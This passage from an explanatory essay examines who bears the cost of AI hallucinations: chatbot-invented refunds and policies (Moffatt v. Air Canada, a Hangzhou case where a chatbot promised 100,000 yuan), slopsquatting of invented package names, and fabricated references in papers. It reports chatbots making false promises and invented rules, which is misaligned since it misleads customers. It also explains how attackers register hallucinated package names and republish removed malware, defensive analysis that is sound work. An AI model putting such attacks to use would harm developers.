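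The sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the amount Giacomelli still owed on the car as the amount the dealer would pay. That is closer to misreading a number than inventing one. Giacomelli had also made a slightly higher counteroffer instead of accepting. A lawyer whom CBC consulted still thought it reasonable for him to believe they had a deal, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting to "lock it in", but no court tested that view.

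Honouring a chatbot's mistake can be expensive. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an essay published at Syracuse University, cites an anonymous British post from February 2026 about a chatbot that created an 80% discount, which a customer used for an order of more than £8,000. The essay argues that courts should apply the ordinary law of apparent authority, under which a business is bound by its agent's promise if a reasonable customer would believe the agent had the power to make it. An 80% discount is a hard case under that rule, because a customer might well suspect that nobody had approved it.

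Honouring an invented policy also helps only when the policy favours the customer. Adopting Sam's rule would have made things worse, so Anysphere had to disown it.

### How far *Moffatt* reaches

*Moffatt* does not bind any court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to fellow law academics, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases to follow. Air Canada also offered little defence. An employee represented it, and members of the email discussion, which included Daly (2024), noted that the tribunal normally excludes lawyers. Business Law Today concedes that *Moffatt* is not a court decision but calls it a "helpful reminder" that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Lawyers still refer to the case. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*,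 began their discussion of South African companies with it in October 2026.

The clearest official support comes from Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. This is guidance and not a ruling on a particular chatbot, but the possible penalties are far larger than anything Rivers could order.

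German courts have also held operators responsible for AI-generated statements about third parties. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a Hamburg ruling about Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had generated a false claim that an association received government money. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that on 9 June a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI search summaries that tied two publishers to scams. In granting a temporary injunction, the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The injured parties in both cases were the subjects of the statements, not customers who had believed them, so neither court needed to consider reliance.

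A third German case is closer to *Moffatt*. A consumer association sued Aesthetify, which runs a medical practice's website, over false statements by the site's chatbot. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Germany's highest civil court may therefore rule on a company's liability for what its chatbot says, and its ruling would carry far more authority than a small-claims tribunal's.

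The main ruling against holding the operator liable comes from China. A user asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and added a promise, quoted in City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000*: "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan." It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

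CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court held that an AI system cannot itself make a legally binding promise, and that this one was not acting as the developer's agent, representative or messenger. The court also held that the user could not reasonably rely on the promise because such output is so unpredictable. It found the developer not at fault for the false campus information, because the developer had taken the industry's usual measures to improve accuracy and had warned users clearly enough.

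The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Chinese developer did not run the university and could not be expected to know every campus in the country, whereas Air Canada only had to know its own fares. The user in the Chinese case also suffered no actual harm, so a claim like Moffatt's would have failed on the fifth element. An offer of 100,000 yuan in the middle of an argument is also much harder to believe than a 90-day refund window.

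The promise itself is harder to reconcile with the Chinese court's position, because it concerned the developer's own money and the developer knew it had no such compensation scheme. If other courts decide that a chatbot's statements can never bind the company behind it, a customer whose chatbot invented a refund promise could not enforce that promise as a contract and would have to prove negligence, as Moffatt did.

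### Disclaimers and insurance

A company might try to avoid liability by posting a notice that its chatbot makes mistakes. *Moffatt* does not settle whether that would work. Air Canada argued that terms in its tariff, the airline's standard contract, protected it, but it never gave the tribunal a copy, and Rivers refused to take its word for what the terms were. He also found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable "in the circumstances", and a prominent warning beside the answer could have changed that finding.

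The Hangzhou court gave real weight to such warnings, which the developer had put on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, concludes from the case that AI providers in China need clear warnings to avoid liability when users rely on AI output. The Munich court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. But that ruling doesn't show that a warning would fail to protect an operator from a customer's claim, because the Munich case involved a false accusation against someone else, which a warning to the person reading the summary could hardly excuse.

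Disclaimers make more sense for general-purpose chatbots than for customer-service ones. A warning to check important facts elsewhere is useful when users have an independent source to consult. On an airline's website, following that warning means checking one of the airline's statements against another, which Rivers thought customers should not have to do. A label such as Anysphere's "AI" tag gives customers a reason to be careful, but they still can't tell from it whether the policy they are reading exists.

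A company that can't pass the risk to its customers can still insure against it. PYMNTS reports that in May 2025 Lloyd's of London launched insurance, sold through a startup called Armilla, for court claims by customers or others harmed by an underperforming AI product. This supports the case for operator liability because a company, unlike a bereaved passenger, can spread an occasional loss across its whole business. But insurance for court claims might not have paid for Cursor's lost subscriptions, and Air Canada could easily pay C$812 without it. Insurance would matter more if a chatbot repeated one error to thousands of people and many of them sued.

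### Customers who never complain

Moffatt kept a screenshot, filed the form, exchanged emails with the airline for months and then went to a tribunal, which ruled 15 months after the first application. Most people would probably have given up with C$650.88 at stake. The order did not require the airline to pay anyone else who had received the same answer from the chatbot.

Liability also gives companies an uneven incentive to fix chatbot errors. A company finds out about an invented discount when the customer asks for it. But a customer who is told about an invented restriction, such as a shorter deadline for returns, may accept it, and the company keeps the money. A company that responds only to claims would first fix the errors that favor customers.

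Customers in China do complain about AI service in general. The CCPIT's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) cites a consumer association's report on the first half of the year, in which unreliable answers and difficulty reaching a human were common complaints. However, customers can only complain about the wrong answers they notice.

California has addressed the second grievance. From 1 January 2027, businesses there must try to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of a request, or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This would have helped a Cursor user who doubted Sam, if the person who answered knew the policy. It does less for someone who believes the chatbot's refusal and never asks for a person.

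A consumer association brings lawsuits like the one against Aesthetify, so they don't depend on an individual customer's persistence. The association asked for an order to stop the false statements, which would protect future customers but not repay earlier ones. The CMA also wants an experienced person to regularly read a chatbot's exchanges with customers and any complaints. A reviewer who knows the returns policy could spot a wrongly refused refund even if the customer never questioned it.

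## The case for barriers in registries and install tools: invented package names

If a model invents a software package, any stranger can publish a real one under that name, and people who then follow the model's advice run the stranger's code. Outsiders could not have done the same with Sam's one-device rule, which only Anysphere could have adopted, or with *Varghese*, which no lawyer can add to the law reports.

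A *package* is a bundle of ready-made code that other programs can use. Most programmers use packages for tasks such as reading image files or sending email, and install them by typing `pip install` (for Python) or `npm install` (for JavaScript) followed by the package's name. The install tool finds that name in the registry, downloads the files, and does the same for every other package the first one needs (its *dependencies*). The downloaded code can run with the programmer's permissions, either during installation or when a program first loads it, so it can often read the passwords and access keys on that computer.

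On npm and PyPI, a package name goes to whoever registers it first. Churilov puts the number of registered names at about 4.2 million on npm and 857,000 on PyPI in July 2026. When a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the install command fails and does no harm. Once someone has registered the name, the same command installs that person's package.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers considered in 2021 whether code-writing models might recommend malicious packages, and rated the risk as low. The word *slopsquatting*, which draws on "slop", a common insult for AI output, came later, in the spring of 2025. Gooding (2025) credits Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, with coining it, and Andrew Nesbitt, creator of the package-tracking service Ecosyste.ms, with popularizing it.

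### Why developers can't do the checking

A lawyer who signs a brief has a duty to read its citations, of which there are perhaps a few dozen. One install command can bring in hundreds of packages, most of which the developer never chose, because the installer also fetches each package's dependencies. As Spracklen and colleagues point out, one infected package in that chain can compromise a whole product.

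Looking up a package name also fails to protect developers once an attacker has registered the invented name, because the search leads to a page with a description, a version number and an install command, all written by the attacker. Spracklen and colleagues therefore dismiss the defence of comparing a model's suggestions with a list of existing packages, since an attacker can get onto the list by publishing a package.

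The registry is in a better position because it has records of when someone registered a name, what else that account has published and whether malware was once removed under the same name. The install tool handles the package before any of its code runs, so it can block the installation or at least prompt the developer to confirm. Proposals include reserved names, waiting periods for new packages and lists of approved packages.

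PyPI has accepted part of this job. In April 2025 it was working on better detection of names that imitate its top projects (Claburn, 2025). But Claburn also quotes advice that users should check for themselves that a package is well known, that its name has no typos and that somebody has reviewed its contents. Very few developers will review a package's contents before every installation, and checking for typos doesn't help much because an invented name can be spelled correctly.

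### How often models invent package names

The usual baseline is a study that Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models from 2023 and early 2024. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, and the rest were open models that anyone could download. The prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and tasks that another model had written from the descriptions of popular packages. The models wrote 576,000 code samples in response.

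The researchers collected package names from any install commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages the task required, once showing it the code and once the original prompt, because a developer who hits an error might well ask the same. A name counted as invented if it was missing from a January 2024 list of all PyPI or npm packages.

Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% referred to packages that didn't exist. The average was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. The models invented 205,474 different names.

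A name that comes up only once is of little use to an attacker, so the researchers tested how often invented names recurred. They took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Of all the different invented names, 81% came from only one model. Confusion between programming languages explains some of them, since 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

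Churilov ran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. The fourth version of his paper, from November 2026, replaces all the numbers in the first three.

| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov, version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16 | 5 |
| Code samples | 576,000 | 199,840 |
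| Invented share of package mentions | 5.2% (commercial), 21.7% (open) | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Different invented names | 205,474 | 2,282 |
| Language with the higher rate | JavaScript | Python |

The share of answers containing at least one invented package was 2.2% to 3.4% in 2026. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate on this measure but the highest per mention, because it declined or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, was in the middle of the commercial models on both measures, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least for this one.

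### Import names

It is easy to overcount invented packages because a Python package can have one name for installation and another for import. For example, developers install the image library Pillow as `Pillow` but load it with `import PIL`. Many packages have no registry entry under their import name, so anyone who searches the registry for that name may count correct code as an invention.

Churilov made this mistake in the first three versions of his paper. He has since removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions he had counted as invented for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 189 of the 296 were import names of real packages. Most of the others were packages that already existed when the model named them, or strings that no registry would accept as a name. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth, and the number of names that all five models invented fell from 127 to 104.

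He still counts an import name as invented if a model put it in an install command at least once. That seems right, because the command would fetch whatever somebody had registered under that name. He probably still overcounts somewhat, since his table for matching import names to packages covers about 1,157 common ones and rarer mismatches still count as inventions.

Modules that come with Python can cause a similar error because they need no installation and have no PyPI entry of their own. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), counting them as invented would have raised eight models' average hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%. None of the names in Churilov's data was such a module.

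Even the corrected 24.7% is about five times the rates of Churilov's five models. Model size is probably one reason, since the eight include very small models. One of them, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, named 100,896 packages, of which 48,330 didn't exist. Churilov limits his conclusion to leading models, and developers who run small ones on their own computers may still see rates like those of 2024.

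The 2024 and 2026 studies are also less comparable than their shared prompts suggest. Spracklen and colleagues deliberately ignored import statements and got most of their names by asking models to list packages. Churilov took names from the answers, including import statements, and asked no follow-up questions. This is probably one reason he found far fewer names, along with his smaller sample and the absence of weak models. The best models had nearly the same rate in 2024 (3.59%) and 2026 (3.63%), but the difference in method could hide a real change in either direction.

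### Whether people install invented packages

An invented name does harm only if somebody registers it and somebody else installs it. Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes the best-known test of whether people install such packages. Lanyado, then at Lasso Security, had noticed models recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`, which didn't exist. He registered the name with an empty package and reported in March 2024 that it had received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated scanners also download new packages, so he uploaded a second one with a meaningless name to see how many downloads scanners alone would produce.

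According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, the Chinese company Alibaba told users of one of its research projects to install his package.

The test is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has a command-line tool called huggingface-cli, but the package that contains it has a different name. Someone who knew the tool could easily have guessed the wrong install command without asking a chatbot, and anyone who followed Alibaba's instructions would have copied it. Lanyado's post also gives no download figure for the meaningless package. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count, of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and says their cause is unclear. The test does show that a plausible wrong name can attract thousands of downloads, whether a person or a chatbot first came up with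 it.

Larson said that, without more transparency, counting the attempted installations that hallucinations cause is "difficult, and likely impossible" (Claburn, *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything*, The Register, 2025). The security company Aikido had the same problem with a package name that was still getting 233 downloads a week. It could not tell whether developers were following AI advice, reinstalling an old dependency or reading outdated documentation.

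### Whether attackers register them

Within about six months, other people registered 25 of the invented names that Churilov counted, or roughly 1%. One package contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, including a placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22.

It is hard to tell whether 1% is a lot, because the study has no comparison group of equally plausible names that models do not invent. Developers like short, obvious project names, and models tend to invent them, so some of the 25 may be coincidences. Researchers may have registered others to keep them from attackers.

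An accident allowed Churilov to test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. On 29 April 2026 he privately sent PyPI's security team the list of names that all five models had invented. The next day he put the list in his public code repository by mistake, and it stayed there until November. He then compared the published names with unpublished ones that exactly four of the five models had invented, matching them by length and how often they came up. People had registered none of the 87 published names in this comparison and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

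Churilov found no effect of publishing the names, but his test could have detected only a very large one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.9 percentage points fewer registrations among published names to 2.5 points more. He calculated that the study could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5%, so it would probably have missed a doubling. Few attackers may have seen the list, since he knows of only 20 downloads of the archived copy and one public copy of the repository. The result is mildly reassuring about obscure leaks, but it is almost no evidence about a list that attackers were sharing with each other.

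More worryingly, his models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. This doesn't show that the attackers got the names from a model, since they may have chosen them as misspellings of popular packages or for some other reason. npm had put its own placeholder under each of its 13 names, so a developer who installed one at the time would have got something harmless.

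So far, there is much stronger evidence that attackers could exploit invented package names than that they are doing so. Attackers do use registries in other ways, and Spracklen and colleagues cite a count of 245,000 malicious packages in open-source registries in 2023. Churilov followed 2,282 invented names for six months, and one is known to have become a malicious package in that time. A single successful package could still do serious damage, particularly if several companies' models recommend its name.

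### The August 2026 npm campaign

In August 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* described what seemed to be large-scale slopsquatting, a wave of packages that had appeared on npm within 48 hours. All of them downloaded a program that gave the attacker control of the victim's computer. The headline presents the slopsquatting as fact, but in the article the packages only "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names", and there is no example of a model recommending any of them.

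Other security organizations described the same packages differently. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counted 846 components and suggested the attacker was generating names automatically by combining a few recurring words with others. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) listed 789 packages. Neither mentioned names invented by AI. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (2026) called the technique typosquatting.

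CloudSEK's *TXTBOOK* (2026) has the most convincing explanation. Its researchers traced 993 packages and found that the names copy the internal package names of the Russian financial group T-Bank, formerly Tinkoff. By their strict matching, 850 of the 993 names belong to T-Bank, and the others are mostly generic banking terms. Some names include the paths of internal services, which are too specific for anyone to guess. One of the packages, listed as malware in OSV's *MAL-2026-12847* (2026), has "tinkoff" in its name.

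The malware's behaviour also suggests that the attacker was targeting T-Bank. Before contacting the attacker's servers, the malware tries to reach T-Bank's internal software repository, and it continues only if it gets an answer. An attacker targeting anyone who trusted a chatbot would have no reason to include this check.

In *dependency confusion*, an attacker publishes packages on the public registry with the same names as private packages that a company keeps on its own server. If the company has configured its install tool badly, the tool fetches the public version. The developer has asked for the right package, and no language model needs to be involved.

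OpenSourceMalware suspected that the campaign grew out of an earlier one, called Moika, that also focused on Russian financial companies. SafeDep (2026) classed Moika as dependency confusion. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) did the same for packages from late May that seem to belong to Moika.

The August campaign was therefore almost certainly not slopsquatting. A stolen or leaked list of T-Bank's packages explains the names much better, although nobody has published a test of whether models ever suggest them, and a model might have helped the attacker write variations. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack succeeded against anyone.

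The label matters because the two attacks need different barriers. Blocking every name that models are known to invent from the registry would have done little or nothing to stop this campaign. CloudSEK recommends that companies configure their tools so that they never look up private package names in the public registry. That would not protect a developer who asks for an invented package and expects it to come from the public registry.

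The campaign offers some evidence of how well npm copes with malicious packages in general. On 1 August npm removed nine of the first ten. The attacker was publishing again about 25 hours later, and by 3 August three of the removed names had live malicious versions again. Almost every account published a single package, so closing an account achieved little. Many of the packages also did not run their code until a program loaded them, so an install tool that only blocks installation scripts would not stop them. This supports the researchers who want checks before a package becomes available, as well as removal afterwards.

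### What registries already block

Some existing barriers already work. PyPI keeps a list of names that nobody may register, and it treats some differently written names as the same. When Churilov sent PyPI more than 100 names that his models shared, its security team replied that outsiders could register only 41 of them under these rules. On npm, four of the 16 shared names begin with a prefix that belongs to the Ember project, so nobody else can publish under them.

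Lanyado found something similar for other programming languages. The registry for Microsoft's .NET reserves prefixes for companies such as Google. Go has no central registry, and many of the invented Go packages pointed to web domains or user accounts that already had owners.

PyPI and npm could also make many invented recommendations useless to attackers by stopping outsiders from registering a short list of names. The 104 names that all five models invented are under 5% of the different names Churilov found, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions in his sample, or about 42%. New models may invent different names, so the registries would have to keep updating the list.

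To do that, they would need people to send them names, and npm was not set up to receive them. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer took outside reports and its support site sent him to a bug-bounty programme that didn't suit academic findings. A security company reviewed his npm names instead.

Blocking unregistered names also doesn't protect against names that are already taken. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, had two Llama models write Python code and ran the package names through a detector. Half of the 179 mentions it flagged as invented were of packages that already existed on PyPI, though about a third of the prompts were designed to provoke mistakes. They describe these packages as squats or poor-quality lookalikes, but the detector relies mainly on how many maintainers a package lists and whether it links to GitHub. A legitimate project that is new or abandoned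 can look much like a malicious one. One of the flagged names was PIL, the original image library that Pillow replaced.

Any rule about new registrations has the same difficulty. If PyPI and npm had refused all 2,282 of Churilov's names from April 2026, they would have stopped one known piece of malware, but also turned away the publishers of 22 packages whose contents nobody has reported on. Some of those publishers may only have wanted an obvious name for their own work.

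## The case for screening by publishers: invented references

Journals, conferences and preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before peer review) already decide which manuscripts to take, whereas PyPI and npm accept new packages without reviewing them. Every manuscript includes its reference list, so the publisher can look up each entry once for all later readers. Biomedical papers cite about 50 works on average, and hardly any reader will check them all.

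A publisher that finds an invented reference before publication can also send the paper back to its authors. After publication, only the journal can correct or retract the article. If the journal does nothing, the reference stays in the published version, where other authors may copy it and search engines may list it as a real work.

Automated reference checking cost a few cents per paper in research by Russinovich and colleagues, cited in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026). arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, receives roughly 40,000 papers a month, so checking them all at five cents each would cost about $2,000. Confirming the results would cost more, because a person has to do it. Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, and all five flagged many real references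 as suspect.

Supporters of screening want publishers to check reference lists because a great many authors evidently don't. Few supporters would dispute that authors remain responsible for their own lists.

### How many invented references get through

The largest study of the problem is by Zhao and colleagues, from May 2026. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mostly social science and law) and a random 10% sample of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

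They first looked up each title in two large open indexes. For the references that didn't match, a language model then removed non-academic sources and corrected misread titles. That left 1.54% unmatched, and a Google Scholar search reduced this further.

Some of the remaining references are real works that no index covers, so Zhao and colleagues attributed only the rise above the pre-chatbot rate to language models. Their baseline was November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the unmatched rate had been fairly steady until then. They also allowed for changes in which journals authors cite, so a shift towards poorly indexed journals should not be mistaken for a rise in invented references.

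Suppose a collection contains a million references in a given month, and 0.6% of them are unmatched, up from 0.2% before ChatGPT. The extra 0.4% gives an estimate that language models invented 4,000 of the 6,000 unmatched references. Any one of the 6,000 has a two in three chance of being invented, but the method can't identify which ones are. An editor therefore could not use it to reject a paper, and nobody could fairly use it to accuse an author.

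By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues had no data for roughly the last third of the year, so they fitted an exponential growth curve to the monthly counts and extended it to December. This gave them an estimate of 146,932 invented references for 2025.

The rise could have had other causes, such as recent papers that the indexes had not yet picked up. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describe a check in which eight students searched the web, without using language models, for 400 unmatched references from the third quarter of 2025, 100 from each collection. The share they judged nonexistent was broadly what the method predicted. Papers whose abstracts looked more machine-written also had more unmatched references, which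 also points to language models as a cause.

Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound, because they accepted any reference whose title roughly matched a real one, even if the rest was wrong. They also left out the 18.2% of references that gave no title.

The study found that most invented references are spread across many papers, rather than concentrated in a few worthless ones that anyone could spot. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The other three collections showed the same pattern, though SSRN also had a noticeable number of very bad papers. This is probably the best argument for checking every manuscript, since the typical affected paper looks normal and has a few bad references among many good ones.

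Papers with unmatched references also tend to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last-named authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those of comparable papers without unmatched references. Small teams had higher rates of unmatched references than large ones. A newcomer knows the literature less well, so is less likely to notice that a title doesn't exist, and a lone author has no colleague to notice it for them. As with Pfefferkorn's solo lawyers, authors' own checks seem to be weakest in the papers that most need them.

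### Why another audit found far fewer

In the same month, *The Lancet* published a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues, who had audited PubMed Central and found 4,046 fabricated references, far fewer than 146,932. Topaz also led the test of 26 models on biomedical references.

| | Zhao and colleagues | The *Lancet* audit |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million in four collections | 2.5 million in PubMed Central |
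| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million |
| Period | January 2020 to August 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| What counts as invented | The rise in unmatched titles since November 2022 | A reference whose title is in none of four indexes |
| Result | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 | 4,046 in 2,810 papers |

The difference in coverage explains only part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone (apparently scaled up from their sample), about twice as many as Topaz's team found there in three years. At around 50 references per paper, Zhao's 0.27% rate works out at more than 1,000 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with the *Lancet* audit's figure of 51 for the end of 2025.

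The main reason is probably the choice of references to check. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the *Lancet* team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed index gives each article, and excluded the other 23%. A paper that doesn't exist has no such number, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried the number of a real article. The language model may have supplied that number, or a publisher's software may have attached the nearest match. A reader who commented on the audit suspected that the most blatant fakes were among the excluded references, which seems very likely.

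The audit also had to be stricter because it labels individual references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the team compared each reference with the record for its identifier, ran the mismatches through several filters, and then searched four indexes for the remaining titles. The system's precision was 91%, so about nine in 100 references it flagged as fabricated were not. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the team did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system catches. If recall is low, the true number of fabricated references could be many times higher.

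The audit gives better evidence of the trend than of the total. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and over the opening seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277. The team used the same method throughout, so it probably missed a similar share each year, which makes the tenfold rise hard to dismiss. Topaz and his colleagues are more cautious about the cause. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, may account for some of the increase. In one surgical journal, the same two authors were named on 11 papers from 2025 that together contained 15 fabricated references.

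Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, called the findings serious but told Retraction Watch that the letter left out a lot of detail about how the AI system worked. Her criticism applies more to the individual labels than to the rise in invented references, which Zhao and colleagues found independently using a very different method.

A publisher could use Zhao and colleagues' study for a better estimate of how many invented references to expect, and the *Lancet* audit for a list of articles to correct.

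### What moderators and journals catch

arXiv's moderators don't routinely check references. They often judge a submission by its title and abstract, and look more closely if something seems odd or if software flags it. Zhao and colleagues, who include arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, were able to study 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025 invented references made up 2.2% of the references in rejected papers, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators were therefore stopping some of the affected papers, mostly for other reasons. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got onto the site.

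Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. Editors, reviewers, copy-editors and authors had together removed the rest. The estimate excludes preprints that journals rejected, so journals may filter out somewhat more than this.

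In most cases nobody was screening, so the two percentages show how little moderation and peer review catch when no one looks up the references, not that screening fails. Reviewers concentrate on a paper's methods and conclusions, and an unfamiliar title in a list of 50 attracts little attention. More prestigious journals did only slightly better. Zhao and colleagues found clearly lower rates in the top tenth of biomedical journals by citation impact and clearly higher rates in the bottom tenth, but no steady trend in between.

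According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit by February 2026. Many publishers presumably didn't know about the references, which is a reason to screen old articles as well as new submissions. Topaz recommends both, and points out that better models won't remove fabricated references already in print.

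Some publishers have started screening for invented references. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns articles with questionable references to their authors, and usually rejects a submission if more than a small proportion of its references are questionable. PLOS, a large open-access publisher, was still "exploring options" for screening across its journals.

Small journals can do this too. In March 2026 the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the scholar Sarah Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving her work. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) presents this as more than an editor's duty, which suggests that few people in Richardson's position ever hear about it. Many researchers are probably in that position. Zhao and colleagues found that when invented references name identifiable researchers, those researchers have 69% more publications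 on average than the people named in comparable real references. Established scholars thus receive credit, and possibly blame, for work they never did.

Editors, like authors, can cite invented references. Retraction Watch reported in *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors. An automatic check applied to everyone, including editors, would have flagged at least some of them before publication.

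### Conferences and their penalties

In computer science, researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, where volunteers review thousands of papers by a deadline. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, checked 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. It reported about 100 invented references in 53 of them, or 1.1%. It had also found more than 50 invented references in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

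GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding fabricated references, but academic researchers have reported higher rates. Russinovich and colleagues estimated that about one in twenty 2025 papers across NeurIPS and the computer security conference USENIX Security had at least two likely fabricated references. That is more than four times GPTZero's rate for NeurIPS, even though GPTZero counted any paper with at least one. The two teams probably used different criteria to distinguish fabricated references from badly garbled ones, so the true rate at NeurIPS remains uncertain.

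*Testing Our Foundations* cites a study by Sakai and colleagues, who found that the number of papers with hallucinated references at language-technology conferences rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. At the main American conference on computing education, researchers confirmed by hand 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 papers and 17 in the 2026 papers. The 17 appeared in 2.3% of the 2026 papers.

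The 2026 meeting of ACL, the main language-technology conference, comes closest to a real trial of screening. Its organizers checked the final versions of accepted papers and, as Badalova and Mayr report, found citations to nonexistent literature in more than 100 of them. This supports the case for screening because the organizers caught these papers before publication, after reviewers had let them through.

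The penalties vary:

- ACL's chairs issued a statement on "desk rejecting" papers with hallucinated references, which means refusing them on the organizers' own authority.
- ICLR announced in November 2025 that it considers hallucinated references a violation of its code of ethics and desk-rejects papers that contain them.
- NeurIPS was more lenient about the papers that GPTZero had flagged. It told *Fortune* magazine that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.
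- arXiv has gone furthest. Researchers who use hallucinated references now face a ban from the site, according to a 2026 *Nature* news article that Badalova and Mayr cite.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two papers a month. Gault (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in two years and that moderators were struggling to keep up. The limit could help a little with invented references, because authors who cite them have been increasing their output unusually fast. But it doesn't affect someone who submits one careless paper a year, and invented references are spread thinly, which suggests there are many such authors.

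Rejection seems a better penalty than a ban in most cases. It delays publication by months, which should be enough to make the authors check next time, and they can fix the paper and submit it elsewhere. A ban does more damage if the checker was wrong. It may also punish co-authors who never touched the reference list, although they did put their names on the paper. Someone has to find the invented reference before either penalty can apply, so arXiv can't use bans instead of screening.

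### Reports that no journal screens

Governments and consulting firms usually publish their own reports, so journals don't check them. In May 2025 an American government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released a report on children's health that cited studies that did not exist. The White House described the errors as formatting problems, and the government posted a corrected version. The government did not confirm at the time that anyone had used a language model, but Zhao and colleagues include the report among their examples of hallucinated content in public policy.

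A few months later the consulting firm Deloitte had to reissue a report it had written for the Australian government on automated penalties in the country's welfare system. According to the correction note, quoted in Willison (2025), Deloitte had fixed faulty citations and reference entries, and also its summary of a court case, so the report had contained a misrepresented source as well as invented ones. The changes, according to the note, "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee.

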